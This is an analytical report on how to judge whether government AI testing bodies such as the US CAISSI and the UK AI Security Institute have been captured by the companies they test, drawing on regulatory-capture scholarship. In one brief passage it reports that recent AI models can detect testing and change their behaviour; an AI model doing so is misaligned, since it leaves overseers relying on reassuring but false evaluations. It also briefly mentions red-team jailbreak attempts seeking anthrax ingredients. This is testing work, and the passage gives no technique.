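# How to tell whether an AI testing body has been captured by industry: standards of evidence

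## What regulatory capture means and what AI testing bodies do

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry steers its regulation away from the public interest and toward its own. Scholars have used the idea since the 1950s to explain why agencies created to restrain railways, airlines or banks sometimes end up protecting them. Since 2023, several governments have set up bodies that test advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities. These bodies work closely with the few companies whose models they test, which makes it easy to accuse them of capture.

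### The idea and its definition

People suspected regulators of favouring the industries they oversaw before the term "regulatory capture" existed. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek the repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal regulator of railways. Olney expected the commission to lean further toward "the business and railroad view of things" as it aged, and to shield the railways from harsher laws. In 1952 the political scientist Samuel Huntington argued that the commission was declining because it had come to depend on the railways for political support. In 1955 another political scientist, Marver Bernstein, described a life cycle in which regulatory commissions start out zealous, then become passive and friendly to the industry as they age.

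The economist George Stigler gave the idea its best-known form in 1971. In his theory, regulation can serve an industry without the regulator first going through a slow decline. The industry acquires regulation, which is then "designed and operated primarily for its benefit", because firms want things that only the state can give them, such as barriers against new competitors, and politicians want the votes and money that firms can supply. Stigler also held that researchers should infer a regulation's purpose from its effects, by finding who gained and concluding that the gain was intended.

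Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, complain that later scholars adopted this way of inferring capture too readily and so found it almost everywhere. Commentators also blamed capture for the financial crisis of 2007–2009 and the Gulf oil spill of 2010, usually on thin evidence. Even Olney's letter, which is often cited as evidence of capture, records only the prediction of one lawyer with a stake in the outcome, and is not evidence that the commission later took the railways' view.

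Their own definition asks for more. Regulatory capture, for Carpenter and Moss, is the result or process by which an industry, through its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly directs the regulation that governs it away from the public interest and toward its own interests, whether in law or in application. The terms need some unpacking:

- *Consistently or repeatedly*: one decision that pleases a company is not capture.
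- *In law or application*: firms may bend the statute itself, or the way officials carry it out.
- *Public interest*: Carpenter and Moss do not choose between the settled will of democratic majorities and the calculations of welfare economics as its measure, but anyone who alleges capture must state an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could show to be wrong.
- *Regulated industry*: this is shorthand, since a labour union or an activist group could also twist regulation to its own ends.
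- *Intent and action*: firms must knowingly push. That they benefit is not enough, because an industry can also gain from bureaucratic drift, coincidence, official mistakes or perfectly good regulation.

Carpenter and Moss concede that requiring intent will make them miss some real cases. They accept this because they think false diagnoses are currently far more common than missed ones. They also treat capture as a matter of degree, and they use the definition to derive a three-part test for anyone who alleges it.

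### What a testing body does

In this report, a testing body is a government organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities or weak safeguards, whether or not it has power over their release. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the founding document of the British body, gives two reasons for having one. Developers do their own safety research, but to no common standard of quality, and some tests bear on national security and require very sensitive knowledge that only governments hold.

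A company preparing to release a model first lets the government's testers use it, normally under a voluntary agreement. The testers then try to establish what the model can do and how well its safeguards hold. According to NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* page, the US centre's cyber team uses automated and human-assisted tests to measure how far models can help find software vulnerabilities and write code that exploits them. A chemical and biological team evaluates models that predict and design biological molecules. Other staff attack the safeguards directly, for example by "jailbreaking", which means finding inputs that make a model give help its developer trained it to refuse. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four experts in London asking a chatbot, in various ways, for the ingredients of weaponised anthrax, then turning to a custom algorithm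 when it declined.

A test's result depends on how much effort the testers put in, as well as on the model. In July 2026 the British institute warned that the result of a cyber test can be interpreted only alongside the computing budget used, and that developers and policymakers who rely on tests with smaller computing budgets risk underestimating a model (MLex, *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns*, 2026).

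The testers report their findings to their own government and to the developer, which can fix weaknesses before release. Some findings appear in the developer's system card, the document that a company publishes alongside a model to describe its capabilities and safety tests. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a July 2026 article, found that the cards for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models listed multiple vulnerabilities that the British institute had discovered, and none from the US centre. That is weak evidence about the quality of the American work, because a company chooses what goes into its own card and a government may ask for findings to be kept private.

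The testing body publishes its own results last, if at all. The AI Security Institute, the British body, has published a comparison of the cyber skills of open-weight models, which anyone can download, and closed ones. Two recent open models performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier; through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The American centre has published an assessment of one of the same open models, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. It also writes briefings and memos for officials, which outsiders have no routine way to read.

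### The American and British bodies in late 2026

The US body began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and by the end of September 2026 was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) describes an executive order that replaces the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" across the executive branch, and the latest name matches that change. The centre is a research unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which is part of the Department of Commerce, and it reports to NIST's director.

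The centre is small. Transformer put its 2026 funding at about $15 million, made up of $10 million from Congress and half of a $10 million loan that a government technology fund is paying over two years. The British institute had almost six times the money and more than three times the staff. On 30 September 2026, none of the centre's six teams was hiring.

The centre has almost no legal power. NIST says the leading companies submit models "on a voluntary basis", and neither they nor the federal government have a legal duty to act on the centre's findings. No statute sets out its responsibilities, although a House bill that was moving through committee in the summer of 2026 would do so and raise its funding to $20 million. The federal government can stop a model by other means, as when the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's Mythos and Fable in 2026. But according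 to Transformer, the centre seems to have done its testing only days beforehand, and its evaluations had little influence on the decision.

The centre's mandate plainly favours industry, but that does not establish capture. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick designated the centre "industry's primary point of contact" in the US government, and its duties, as listed in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". Under the Carpenter and Moss definition, capture depends on whether companies asked for this wording or an elected administration wanted it anyway, which the mandate alone does not show.

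The British body opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and was later renamed the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025), then technology secretary, wrote to a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected a focus on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and fraud. In July 2026 the government broke up the institute's parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and responsibility for the institute passed to the Cabinet Office, the ministry at the centre of government (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026). Ball (2026), in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, reported that a new unit at Number 10, the prime minister's office, would be in charge of it.

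The AI Security Institute says it has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of publicly funded computing. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced a further £120 million in October for testing, research and technical standards. Many of the institute's senior people came from the companies whose models it tests. According to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), Jade Leung led the governance team at OpenAI before helping to establish the institute, was its chief technology officer until the end of September 2026, and then became vice-chair.

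The AI Security Institute has money and staff but no legal authority. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that it cannot compel a company to share a model and relies on the goodwill of the leading laboratories. Ministers have described its job as advisory. When asked in October 2025 whether the institute would gain binding regulatory functions, Lloyd (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, answered for the government that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer from April, defined the institute's role as building an evidence base to inform government decisions. By October the same minister was promising to legislate "wherever necessary", in Narayan (2026), *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*. But on 30 November the government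 was still relying on voluntary cooperation. In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Andy Burnham requests transparency from AI companies and offers them the institute's help with independent evaluation, which they can decline.

The British institute seems to have more influence within government than its American counterpart. Transformer credits it with contributing to regulatory regimes and working in partnership with the National Cyber Security Centre. So two bodies with similarly minimal legal standing can differ considerably in influence.

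### Why testing bodies are a hard case

Research on regulatory capture has traditionally studied agencies that set prices, grant licences or keep new airlines off routes. Anyone can look up such a decision and ask whom it helped. An AI testing body may never make decisions of that kind, but it can still be captured without having binding powers, because officials draw on its findings when they consider what to restrict, and companies cite its tests when they present a model as safe to release. Investigators therefore have to look for signs of capture in which models and risks the body chooses to test, how much effort it spends, what results it gets, what it tells ministers, and what it publishes or leaves out.

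Each of these is hard to interpret from outside. If a testing body depends on companies' goodwill for access, a company that resents a report could hand over its next model late, allow less time for testing, or withhold the model entirely. Testers would know this without being threatened. Expertise raises a similar problem. People who understand the most advanced models have often learned by building them, so even a competent, public-spirited testing body would employ former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Their presence shows a possible channel of influence, but doesn't by itself show whether any influence occurred.

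Secrecy makes capture harder to detect, and some of it is justified. No responsible government would publish a working cyber exploit or a recipe for a pathogen. But the same confidential file may also contain findings that would only embarrass a company, and outsiders cannot tell which kind of information it holds. Carpenter and Moss's requirement of intent is especially hard to meet here. If correspondence between testers and companies is confidential, a standard that requires proof of industry action will miss more cases than it would at an agency with public hearings and a published docket.

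*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) observes that oversight assumes the overseer can evaluate what it oversees, and that recent AI models can tell when they are being tested and change their behaviour. Even honest AI testers can therefore report a misleadingly reassuring result, a problem that railway regulators never had with the things they oversaw.

Alarming statements are no easier to interpret. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported that on 30 November 2026 the British institute published a letter telling the prime minister that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems. A captured body would be less likely to write this, so the letter is weak evidence against capture. The institute published it at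 the prime minister's request, so the timing fits political direction as well as it fits independence. Alarm can also serve an industry's interests, since established firms may welcome strict rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to meet.

Suppose a testing body reports that a new model adds little to the risk of cyber-attacks, and the model later proves dangerous. The company may have pressed the testers to soften the report. The testers may have had too little computing power to discover what the model could do. They may have put the worrying part in a classified annex, or a minister who wanted the model on the market may have had it removed. Outsiders would see the same mild report in all four cases, but only the first is capture. Identifying capture therefore requires observable facts that distinguish a captured testing body from one that is weak, secretive or politically directed.

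## The three things a capture claim must prove

Carpenter and Moss turn their definition of capture into a three-part test. Anyone who alleges capture should give a refutable account of the public interest, show that policy shifted away from it and toward the industry, and show that the industry intentionally pursued this shift and was effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it. They call a claim that meets all three parts the gold standard. A claim that falls short can still be worth making, but its author should be careful not to overstate what it establishes.

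They illustrate the difference between plausibility and proof with a murder. Neighbors overhear a bitter argument between a father and son, and days later somebody kills the father. Detectives would have good reason to question the son, but the argument alone would not justify convicting him. They think many capture claims offer about this much evidence.

### A refutable account of the public interest

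Capture turns regulation from one goal toward another, so nobody can detect it without first stating what the proper goal was. Carpenter and Moss require this statement to be "defeasible" in two senses. It must be able to be false, which rules out circular definitions such as "the public interest is whatever an independent agency would do". Its author must also defend it with reasons that others can dispute, because it includes a judgement about the common good.

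Even specialists sometimes infer capture without saying which rules would have served the public. Susan Webb Yackee did so in her chapter of Carpenter and Moss's book, which covers rules that the US Department of Transportation wrote between 2002 and 2005. She based her inference on businesses' disproportionate involvement and consistent influence. Wallach, reviewing the book in *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, objects that her data would look the same if the businesses had simply made better arguments.

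Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests defining the public interest by statutes that Congress has passed, the president has signed and the courts have upheld. An agency is then captured to the extent that special interests have moved its policy away from the statute's purpose. This standard suits an agency with a detailed statute, but the US testing centre has only an industry-friendly mandate from the Commerce Secretary. An investigator who judged the centre by that mandate would have to count much of its deference to companies as part of its job.

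Someone therefore has to write a benchmark, a refutable statement of what the body would do if it served the public. One benchmark might be that the body tests the most capable models of every leading developer before release, puts comparable effort into each, and tells ministers about every dangerous capability it finds, whichever company made the model. A critic could attack this as bad policy, perhaps because testers should spend more time on companies with poor safeguards, and an investigator could check the body's records against it. Neither is possible with a goal such as "promoting safe innovation", which fits almost any record. The investigator should set the benchmark before examining the record, because it is easy to write one around a failure that is already known.

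### A shift toward the industry

A capture claim must show that a policy moved both away from the public interest and toward the industry's, because either can happen without the other. If a testing body drops its biological tests because of a budget cut, the public loses, but so may companies that relied on the findings to fix their models. If a body keeps a company's trade secrets out of its published reports, the company gets something it wants, perhaps without harming anyone else.

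Both are hard to establish, as the law professor Cary Coglianese explains in The Regulatory Review's *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture*. Suppose an industry persuades a regulator to weaken a proposed standard, so that complying costs companies billions of dollars instead of tens of billions. The industry is better off than under the original proposal, but worse off than with no standard. The public may not have lost anything if the original proposal would have cost far more than it was worth.

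Testing bodies are also so new that they have little history to compare against. A body that favoured the companies from its first day would have no better period in its past. An investigator could instead compare its conduct with the benchmark, or with the conduct of another country's testers who had the same model. The second comparison needs to account for differences in funding, because the British institute is much richer than the American centre, and a poorer body will find less even if no company interferes.

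The usual evidence of a shift is that an agency's decisions match what the industry wants. Carpenter (2014), in *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, writes that several generations of researchers have found such correlations, but few have shown them to be capture. He lists other explanations: the agency may be representing people whose interests happen to match the industry's, it may have sensible reasons to treat some companies differently from others, or the public and the industry may want the same thing on that question. For example, a testing body might spend less time on a developer's new model because it had already tested four earlier versions, and an outsider who saw only the hours would mistake this for favouritism.

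Complexity can also make a regulator look captured. *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, the conclusion to Moss and Carpenter's book, describes a mathematical model by the political scientist Nolan McCarty in which a regulator needs specialised information that only business has. The regulator's decisions can then seem to favour industry even though it is pursuing the public interest, and the result may still be better for the public than a ban or no regulation. Wallach doubts two of the model's assumptions, including that firms fully understand the social costs of what they do. AI developers clearly don't, or they would have less need of outside testers. Even so, testers who rely on a developer to explain how its AI model works are not captured for that reason alone.

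### Action, intent and effect

The last part of the test is the industry's own conduct, which Carpenter and Moss note is very often missing from capture claims. A company must have done something, such as making a request or a threat, offering a job or funding a campaign. Any mechanism counts. Carpenter and Moss's definition covers bribes as well as a regulator who wants to serve the public but fears political or legal retaliation.

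The requirement to prove that the company acted is awkward to apply to testing bodies that depend on voluntary access. If a company hints that it will withhold its next model after a harsh report, and the testers soften the report, the company has acted. If the testers soften it because they think the company might react that way, but nobody at the company has suggested it, the claim does not meet the test, even though the public gets the same soft report.

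Carpenter and Moss are less clear about what the company must intend. At one point they say that firms must "actively and knowingly push regulation away from the public interest", but elsewhere they ask only whether firms deliberately sought the outcome for their own benefit. Executives who want lighter testing usually also believe it is good for the country, and under the stricter standard their sincerity would clear them. The looser standard is more workable. The benchmark and the shift already establish whether the public lost, so it should be enough to show that the company deliberately sought the change for its own advantage.

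A capture claim must also prove that the company's effort worked. Coglianese points out that influence, unlike lobbying, cannot be observed, because it is the difference between what regulators did and what they would have done without the lobbying. To find it, an investigator has to estimate what the regulators would have done.

Suppose a company asks a testing body to delete a paragraph about a weakness in its model's safeguards, and the published report lacks the paragraph. The request proves that the company tried to influence the report, but other records are needed to show whether it succeeded. If the paragraph was already missing from a draft written the week before the request, or a minister had ordered the cut, the request made no difference. If the body routinely publishes similar findings about other companies and had no technical reason to omit this one, the request probably made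 a difference. If the company had shown that the testers set up the model incorrectly, its influence improved the report.

### What commonly passes for proof

Instead of proving capture, people often use the economist George Stigler's rule of inferring a regulation's purpose from who gained. Roger Noll, another economist, replied that this reasoning can hardly fail because all regulation redistributes income. Anyone who looks for winners, and for organisations that represent them, is practically certain to find some.

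Carpenter and Moss give an example from the economist W. Kip Viscusi, who noticed in 1992 that large textile firms no longer sought changes to limits on cotton dust once they had complied with them. Viscusi presumed that the firms now valued the rules as an obstacle to new competitors. That is possible, but inertia, broad public support, or the difficulty of changing anything through Congress would also explain the firms' silence. Even an honest AI testing body will also always benefit someone, because a bad report on one developer's model helps its rivals and a good one helps the developer.

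Motive is also weak evidence of capture, because nearly every company with an unreleased model would like a mild report on it, including the companies that get harsh ones. Carpenter and Moss illustrate the problem with a remark from a character in a P. D. James novel, that every death would be suspicious if one looked only at motive.

Scholars have quoted Richard Olney's 1892 letter about the railway commission for generations. It inspired the work of Huntington and Bernstein and reached the floor of the US Senate. But the letter contains only a prediction, and people who quote it tend to overlook a rival explanation that it suggests. Olney wrote that the commission could be useful to the railways "as its functions have now been limited by the courts", so if its supervision was largely nominal, judges were at least partly responsible. For the letter to count as evidence of capture, a historian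 would have to show what the commission decided in later years and what the railways did to cause those decisions. An AI executive's leaked message saying that the government's testers "see things our way" would need the same kind of support.

The last common substitute is a bad outcome. Coglianese observes that laziness, shortsightedness and incompetence can also produce policies that favour one group at the expense of others. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, adds that a policy's results depend partly on chance, so a reasonable decision can end badly.

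Two episodes involving the US aviation regulator and Southwest Airlines, described in *The Benefits of Capture* (Reiss 2012), show that outcomes can be a poor guide to capture. In 2007, many Southwest planes turned out to be in breach of a safety directive, and some had fatigue cracks. An inspector had apparently raised the problem in 2003, but another inspector was close to the airline's senior managers and nothing happened. Staff at the regulator also warned Southwest about upcoming inspections. In April 2011, a section of a Southwest plane's skin tore off in flight and forced an emergency landing. This event was much more alarming, but accident investigators saw no sign of wrongdoing. The airline, the manufacturer and the regulator had all believed that part of the aircraft was not at risk.

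### Four diagnoses re-examined

Carpenter and Moss's book checks several well-known diagnoses of capture against the historical record. The oldest concerns the Federal Radio Commission, which decided in 1927 not to open more of the radio spectrum to broadcasting. The economist Thomas Hazlett and others treated this as a classic case of existing stations using a regulator to keep out competitors. David Moss and Jonathan Decker found that Hazlett had relied heavily on one source, the periodical *Radio Broadcast*. According to Wallach's account of their chapter, radio engineers opposed expansion because they feared interference, manufacturers because it might make existing sets obsolete, and amateurs because they would lose frequencies to commercial stations. Broadcasters were split, and some were the strongest supporters of expansion. Moss and Carpenter conclude that the evidence of capture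 here is "essentially zero".

Hazlett made a related argument about the Radio Act of the same year, which created the commission. In that account, broadcasters accepted licensing in exchange for protection from new entrants, and politicians gained authority over a new medium. Moss and Fein (2003), in *Radio Regulation Revisited*, answer that legislators repeatedly gave a different reason, which was their fear that a few owners would control the most powerful means of political persuasion yet invented if frequencies became private property. Moss and Fein do not deny that self-interest may have played a role, so their work weakens the claim that capture explains the statute but does not refute it. The case against capture is much stronger for the spectrum decision, because the supposed captors disagreed about what they wanted.

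The Minerals Management Service leased offshore sites to oil companies, regulated drilling and collected the government's royalties. Carrigan (2014), in *Captured by Disaster?*, acknowledges that at first glance the agency was perhaps the clearest case of capture in recent history. In 2008, an inspector general's investigation found that employees had accepted parties, trips and event tickets from the industry, and that two had sexual relationships with industry contacts. In April 2010, the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded, killing 11 workers and releasing about 4.9 million barrels of oil into the Gulf of Mexico. Many commentators connected the disaster to the misconduct.

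The connection is weaker than it looks. The scandal mainly involved roughly 50 people in the revenue collection division of an agency of about 1,600. Carrigan's *Reform in Real Time* also shows that elected leaders had been pushing the agency toward production for 15 years. Between 1982 and 1995, agency staff testified at 22 congressional hearings that dealt substantially with offshore regulation, but they testified at only one between 1996 and 2009. A 2006 law required the agency to try to lease 8.3 million acres within a year, close to 70% of which had previously been off limits. Presidents Bush and Obama both announced more offshore exploration. Voters had also shifted, from putting environmental protection ahead of economic growth by almost four to one in 1990 to favoring growth by 15 percentage points by early 2010.

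This evidence supports political control, in which an agency does what elected leaders want. It does not show why those leaders wanted expansion, which the oil industry certainly supported. But the claim that oil companies captured Congress is different from the claim that they captured the agency, and proving it would require evidence about Congress.

US mine safety regulators go easy on mining companies until an accident makes the news, become strict for a while, and then relax. Critics often attribute this pattern to capture. Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer found that political appointees measurably affected the regulator's actions over and above the industry's influence, and that changes in political leadership and public attention to mine safety together shaped enforcement. They call the pattern "conditional forbearance", meaning that regulators give companies more latitude under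 a government that voters elected to be friendly to business, and less after a disaster. Wallach notes that the remedy depends on whether regulators are following the industry or an elected government. If the industry controlled the regulator, more upright officials could prevent accidents, but if officials were following an elected government, their replacements would do the same. Gordon and Hafer's result is compatible with industry influence, but that influence cannot account for the whole pattern.

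Carpenter and Moss think the case of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry into the US airline business until its abolition, comes nearest to full proof of capture. Critics widely argued that the board's restrictions failed the public, and Wallach reports a consensus that dismantling them made air travel more widely available. Donald Baker, a senior Justice Department lawyer, told a Senate hearing in 1975 that regulatory agencies had generally used their discretion in favour of the people they regulated. The evidence that the board failed the public therefore looks solid, and the evidence that its policy shifted toward the airlines looks fairly solid. But Carpenter and Moss say that proof of action and intent by the airlines, strong enough to explain the board's policy, "remains elusive". Baker was generalising about agencies and did not identify anything a particular airline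 had done. Wallach also reports that leaders of the criticised commissions began the reforms themselves and that the industries put up surprisingly little resistance, which is hard to reconcile with firm industry control.

These cases show which rival explanations an investigator should check first. For an AI testing body, the most likely is political control. A centre that tests less after a change of administration is closer to the case of the mine inspectors than to the popular account of the radio commission. The cases do not establish how often capture claims are wrong, because they were famous examples chosen for a volume that set out to challenge loose diagnoses.

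### How much a sign should change the estimate

Investigators rarely find proof of all three parts at once. They find signs of capture and have to decide how strong each one is as evidence. That depends on how much more often the sign appears in captured bodies than in uncaptured ones.

The numbers in this example are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for testing bodies. Suppose 20 of 100 bodies are captured, and 90% of the captured bodies and 60% of the others employ senior people from the companies, since both need scarce expertise. Then 18 captured bodies and 48 uncaptured ones employ such people. Learning that a body does so raises the probability that it is captured from 20% to 27% (18 of 66). That should barely change an investigator's mind, even though the sign looks damning because almost every captured body has it.

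A rarer sign would be a record of deleting unfavourable findings after a company complained, with no technical reason on file. If this sign appears in 50% of captured bodies and 5% of the others, then 10 captured bodies and 4 uncaptured ones have it, and the probability that a body with the sign is captured rises to 71%.

| Illustrative sign | Share of captured bodies with it | Share of uncaptured bodies with it | Probability of capture if present | Probability of capture if absent |
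|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior staff from the companies | 90% | 60% | 27% | 6% |
| Unexplained deletions after complaints | 50% | 5% | 71% | 12% |

On these numbers, the presence of senior people from the industry is only weak evidence of capture. Their absence is much stronger evidence against it, as the last column shows, because a captured body would seldom lack them. A body with none would therefore have earned some trust.

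Weak signs can also add up, but only if they are independent. Five independent signs, each as weak as the staffing one, would together raise the probability of capture from 20% to about 65%. Critics of an agency often list about that many, such as former company staff, friendly meetings, shared vocabulary and reliance on company data. But these may all follow from the fact that few people understand advanced models. If so, they should count as one weak sign.

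The calculation also depends on the starting figure. An investigator who began at 5% would reach only 34% after finding the unexplained deletions. People who already distrust a testing body and people who trust it can therefore reason correctly from the same record and still disagree. They would do better to argue about how often each sign appears in honest bodies, which evidence could settle.

### Whether requiring intent lets real capture pass

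The main objection to the three-part test is that it misses too many captured regulators. Wallach calls the definition "exceptionally demanding" and notes that even its creators cannot name a case that satisfies it without controversy. The law professor James Kwak has developed the most important alternative, cultural capture, in which regulators adopt the industry's view of problems without striking any deal. Kwak argues that officials adopt views more readily from people they regard as part of their own group, people of higher status, and people they know personally. Officials influenced in this way believe they are serving the public, so an investigator who looks for deals will find none.

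Kwak's main example is US financial regulation before the crisis of 2007–2009. In 2003 the regulator of national banks proposed two rules to exempt them from more state laws and received over 2,700 comment letters. Excluding form letters, the vast majority opposed the rules, but the regulator refused to change its position on the central issue. Kwak asks how financial regulators could have been so wrong in a direction that suited the banks. An unbiased agency's honest mistakes should sometimes hurt the industry and sometimes help it, so a long run of errors in one direction needs an explanation.

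Kwak nevertheless admits that this record does not clearly meet Carpenter and Moss's definition. Plausible arguments for deregulation existed at the time, so it is hard to prove that the policies went against what people could then have known to be the public interest. Some decisions might also have come from an ordinary reading of the law. In *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, Kwak (2016) later "completely" conceded the problem of identifying the cause, because regulatory decisions always have more causes than are needed to explain them and data on officials' social lives are hard to find.

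Carpenter and Moss reply that claims of cultural capture should meet the same standard as claims of any other kind. A change in the intellectual climate counts only if it harmed the public and came from firms' deliberate efforts to shape opinion for their own benefit. Here too, they would rather miss some cases than add to the false diagnoses, which they think are more common. *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application*, a study of rulemaking at the US Food and Drug Administration, gives some support to their view that the label is often misapplied. It found that interest groups used the label inconsistently and tended to call a rule captured when they had not got their way.

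That study shows that accusations of capture are unreliable, but not that capture is rare. Because nobody can count the cases that a demanding test has missed, the claim that false diagnoses outnumber missed ones is a judgement. It may be less accurate for AI testing bodies, where the staff's ties to the companies would make cultural capture likely and secrecy would make it hard to trace.

But dropping the intent requirement creates its own problem. Wallach argues that the idea of cultural capture lets critics avoid debating policy. They consider the arguments of an official who favours strict rules, but presume that one who favours lighter rules is under the industry's influence, and nothing the official says can rebut the charge. A former OpenAI employee who now tests models for a government and thinks a particular risk is small could be culturally captured, but could also be right and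 have better grounds for that view than the critics have for theirs.

It makes sense to keep intent in the definition of capture and to report findings that fall short of it. An investigator can show that a testing body departs from its benchmark in the companies' favour, and say that the cause is unknown. That would still be a serious finding, and reporting it this way follows Carpenter and Moss's advice to be explicit about which component is missing. Some remedies can be tried without knowing the cause. Kwak and others recommend bringing in diverse and independent experts, and Kwak suggests appointing "devil's advocates" inside agencies to argue against the prevailing view. Other remedies depend on the cause. Restricting private contact with companies would help if they had been applying pressure, but would do little about beliefs that testers brought with them from earlier jobs.

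### How much proof a scholar, an auditor and a legislature need

Carpenter and Moss wrote their test mainly for scholars, who have good reason to keep to it. Scholars rarely have to decide by a certain date, and others will repeat their conclusions for decades, as happened with the radio commission. Carpenter and Moss acknowledge that citizens and policymakers will almost always have to judge on inconclusive data.

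Auditors can obtain evidence that scholars cannot. A researcher outside government may be able to establish a benchmark and a shift from published reports, but will seldom see the emails and drafts needed to establish action and effect. In the ProMarket essay, Carpenter thinks inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of US agencies, have the right tools for tracing industry influence but may be too busy to use them. He considers courts poorly suited to deciding whether influence amounts to capture, and warns that universities have their own financial ties to companies and governments. An auditor needs only reasonable suspicion to open an inquiry, but should meet the full test before publishing a finding that a named company captured a testing body, because that finding would damage particular people.

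A legislature has to weigh the consequences of being wrong. If a measure is useful when a body is captured and wasteful when it is not, the legislature should adopt it once the probability of capture exceeds F/(F + M), where F is the harm from acting needlessly and M is the harm from failing to act when capture is real. Suppose, again only for illustration, that making a testing body log all its contacts with companies does one unit of harm if the body is honest, and that leaving a captured body unwatched does nine. The threshold is then 10%, so even a 27% probability of capture is more than enough to require the log. If losing an honest testing body would be four times as harmful as keeping a captured one, the threshold for abolishing the body is 80%, and the 71% from the unexplained deletions would not justify it. Even certainty of capture might not justify abolition, because a body that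 companies have influenced somewhat can still do more good than harm.

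## Stating which kind of capture is alleged, and how much

Someone who says that AI companies have captured a testing body may mean that it keeps small developers out of the market, or that it tests large ones too leniently. Evidence for one accusation can count against the other. If a body doubles the length of its tests at the request of the largest companies, that supports the claim that they are using it against smaller rivals but weakens the claim that they have made it lenient. A critic who treats both stricter and looser testing as signs of capture has made a claim that no evidence could refute.

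People who allege capture should name the kind before anyone looks for evidence. They should also say how much damage it does, because a slightly captured body needs a different remedy from one that does more harm than good.

### Keeping rivals out and weakening the rules

Huntington, Bernstein and Stigler mainly worried about what Carpenter and Moss call entry-barrier capture, in which established firms obtain regulation that newcomers struggle to satisfy, and consumers suffer because fewer firms compete. In corrosive capture, firms make regulation less strict or less costly for themselves by influencing how officials write, apply or enforce it.

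Signs of entry-barrier capture at an AI testing body would include large developers asking for compulsory tests, test fees that are the same for start-ups and large developers, exemptions for models already on sale, and long queues for newcomers. The signs of corrosive capture would be companies asking for less testing and their tests then becoming easier or cheaper.

An uneven burden does not establish entry-barrier capture, because any rule with a fixed cost burdens small firms more, regardless of who wanted it. A $1 million safety test takes a tenth of the revenue of a developer that earns $10 million and a negligible share of a very large developer's, even if the large developer opposed the test. In 1987 the economists Ann Bartel and Lacy Glenn Thomas reported that US workplace-safety and environmental rules fell more heavily on small firms and on industries in Southern states, and called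 this "predation by regulation". Carpenter and Moss cite the study as an example of drawing vast inferences from statistical correlations.

Tobacco regulation in the United States has prompted both diagnoses. In the 1990s the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tried to regulate tobacco under an existing drug law, and the industry resisted. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a contributor to Carpenter and Moss's book, treats the attempt as an agency overcoming capture. But in the 2000s the cigarette maker Philip Morris lobbied for FDA regulation, and Wallach finds it easy to suppose that the company wanted rules that would discourage new competitors. Neither account is proof, but someone who claimed only that "the tobacco industry captured the FDA" could not say whether Philip Morris's lobbying supported the claim or undermined it.

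Moss and Carpenter think corrosive capture is now probably much more common than attempts to expand regulation. Health, safety and environmental rules cover many industries at once, and firms can agree more easily on lower costs for everyone than on a barrier that hurts some of them. This reasoning applies only partly to AI testing, because a testing body deals with a few companies in one industry, much as the old railway and airline regulators did. An investigator should therefore not presume either kind of capture.

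Both kinds can occur together. A body might demand expensive tests from every developer and then apply them leniently to the largest. A critic of such a body needs evidence for each claim, because proving one does not prove the other.

### Two baselines for corrosion

Under Carpenter and Moss's definition, corrosive capture makes regulation less robust than legislators intended or than the public interest requires. These two baselines can lead to different conclusions about the same regulation.

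Suppose a law requires testers to check every new AI model for its ability to help make biological weapons, including small models that plainly lack it. A developer persuades the testers to skip the small models. The testers are then doing less than legislators intended, but the public loses nothing, and gains if the testers spend the time on more dangerous models. Now suppose the law requires tests only for cyber-attacks, and developers talk the testers out of adding a biological test that the public badly needs. The public is worse off, even though the testers still do everything legislators intended.

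The tobacco dispute involved a similar conflict. Wallach points out that every former chief counsel of the FDA opposed the agency's use of the drug law. The law would seemingly have required the agency to ban tobacco, because nobody could show that it was safe. An official who declined to use the law might have been reading it faithfully while leaving a serious public health danger unaddressed.

The statutory baseline also fails if companies helped write the statute, because officials can then carry out the law exactly and still serve the industry. Carpenter and Moss nevertheless think deregulation is less likely to be capture when voters have approved it than when an agency starts it, as federal bank regulators did when they overrode state mortgage laws in the 1990s and early 2000s. By the same reasoning, a minister's public order to test less is weaker evidence of capture than a quiet decision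 by the testers to relax their testing.

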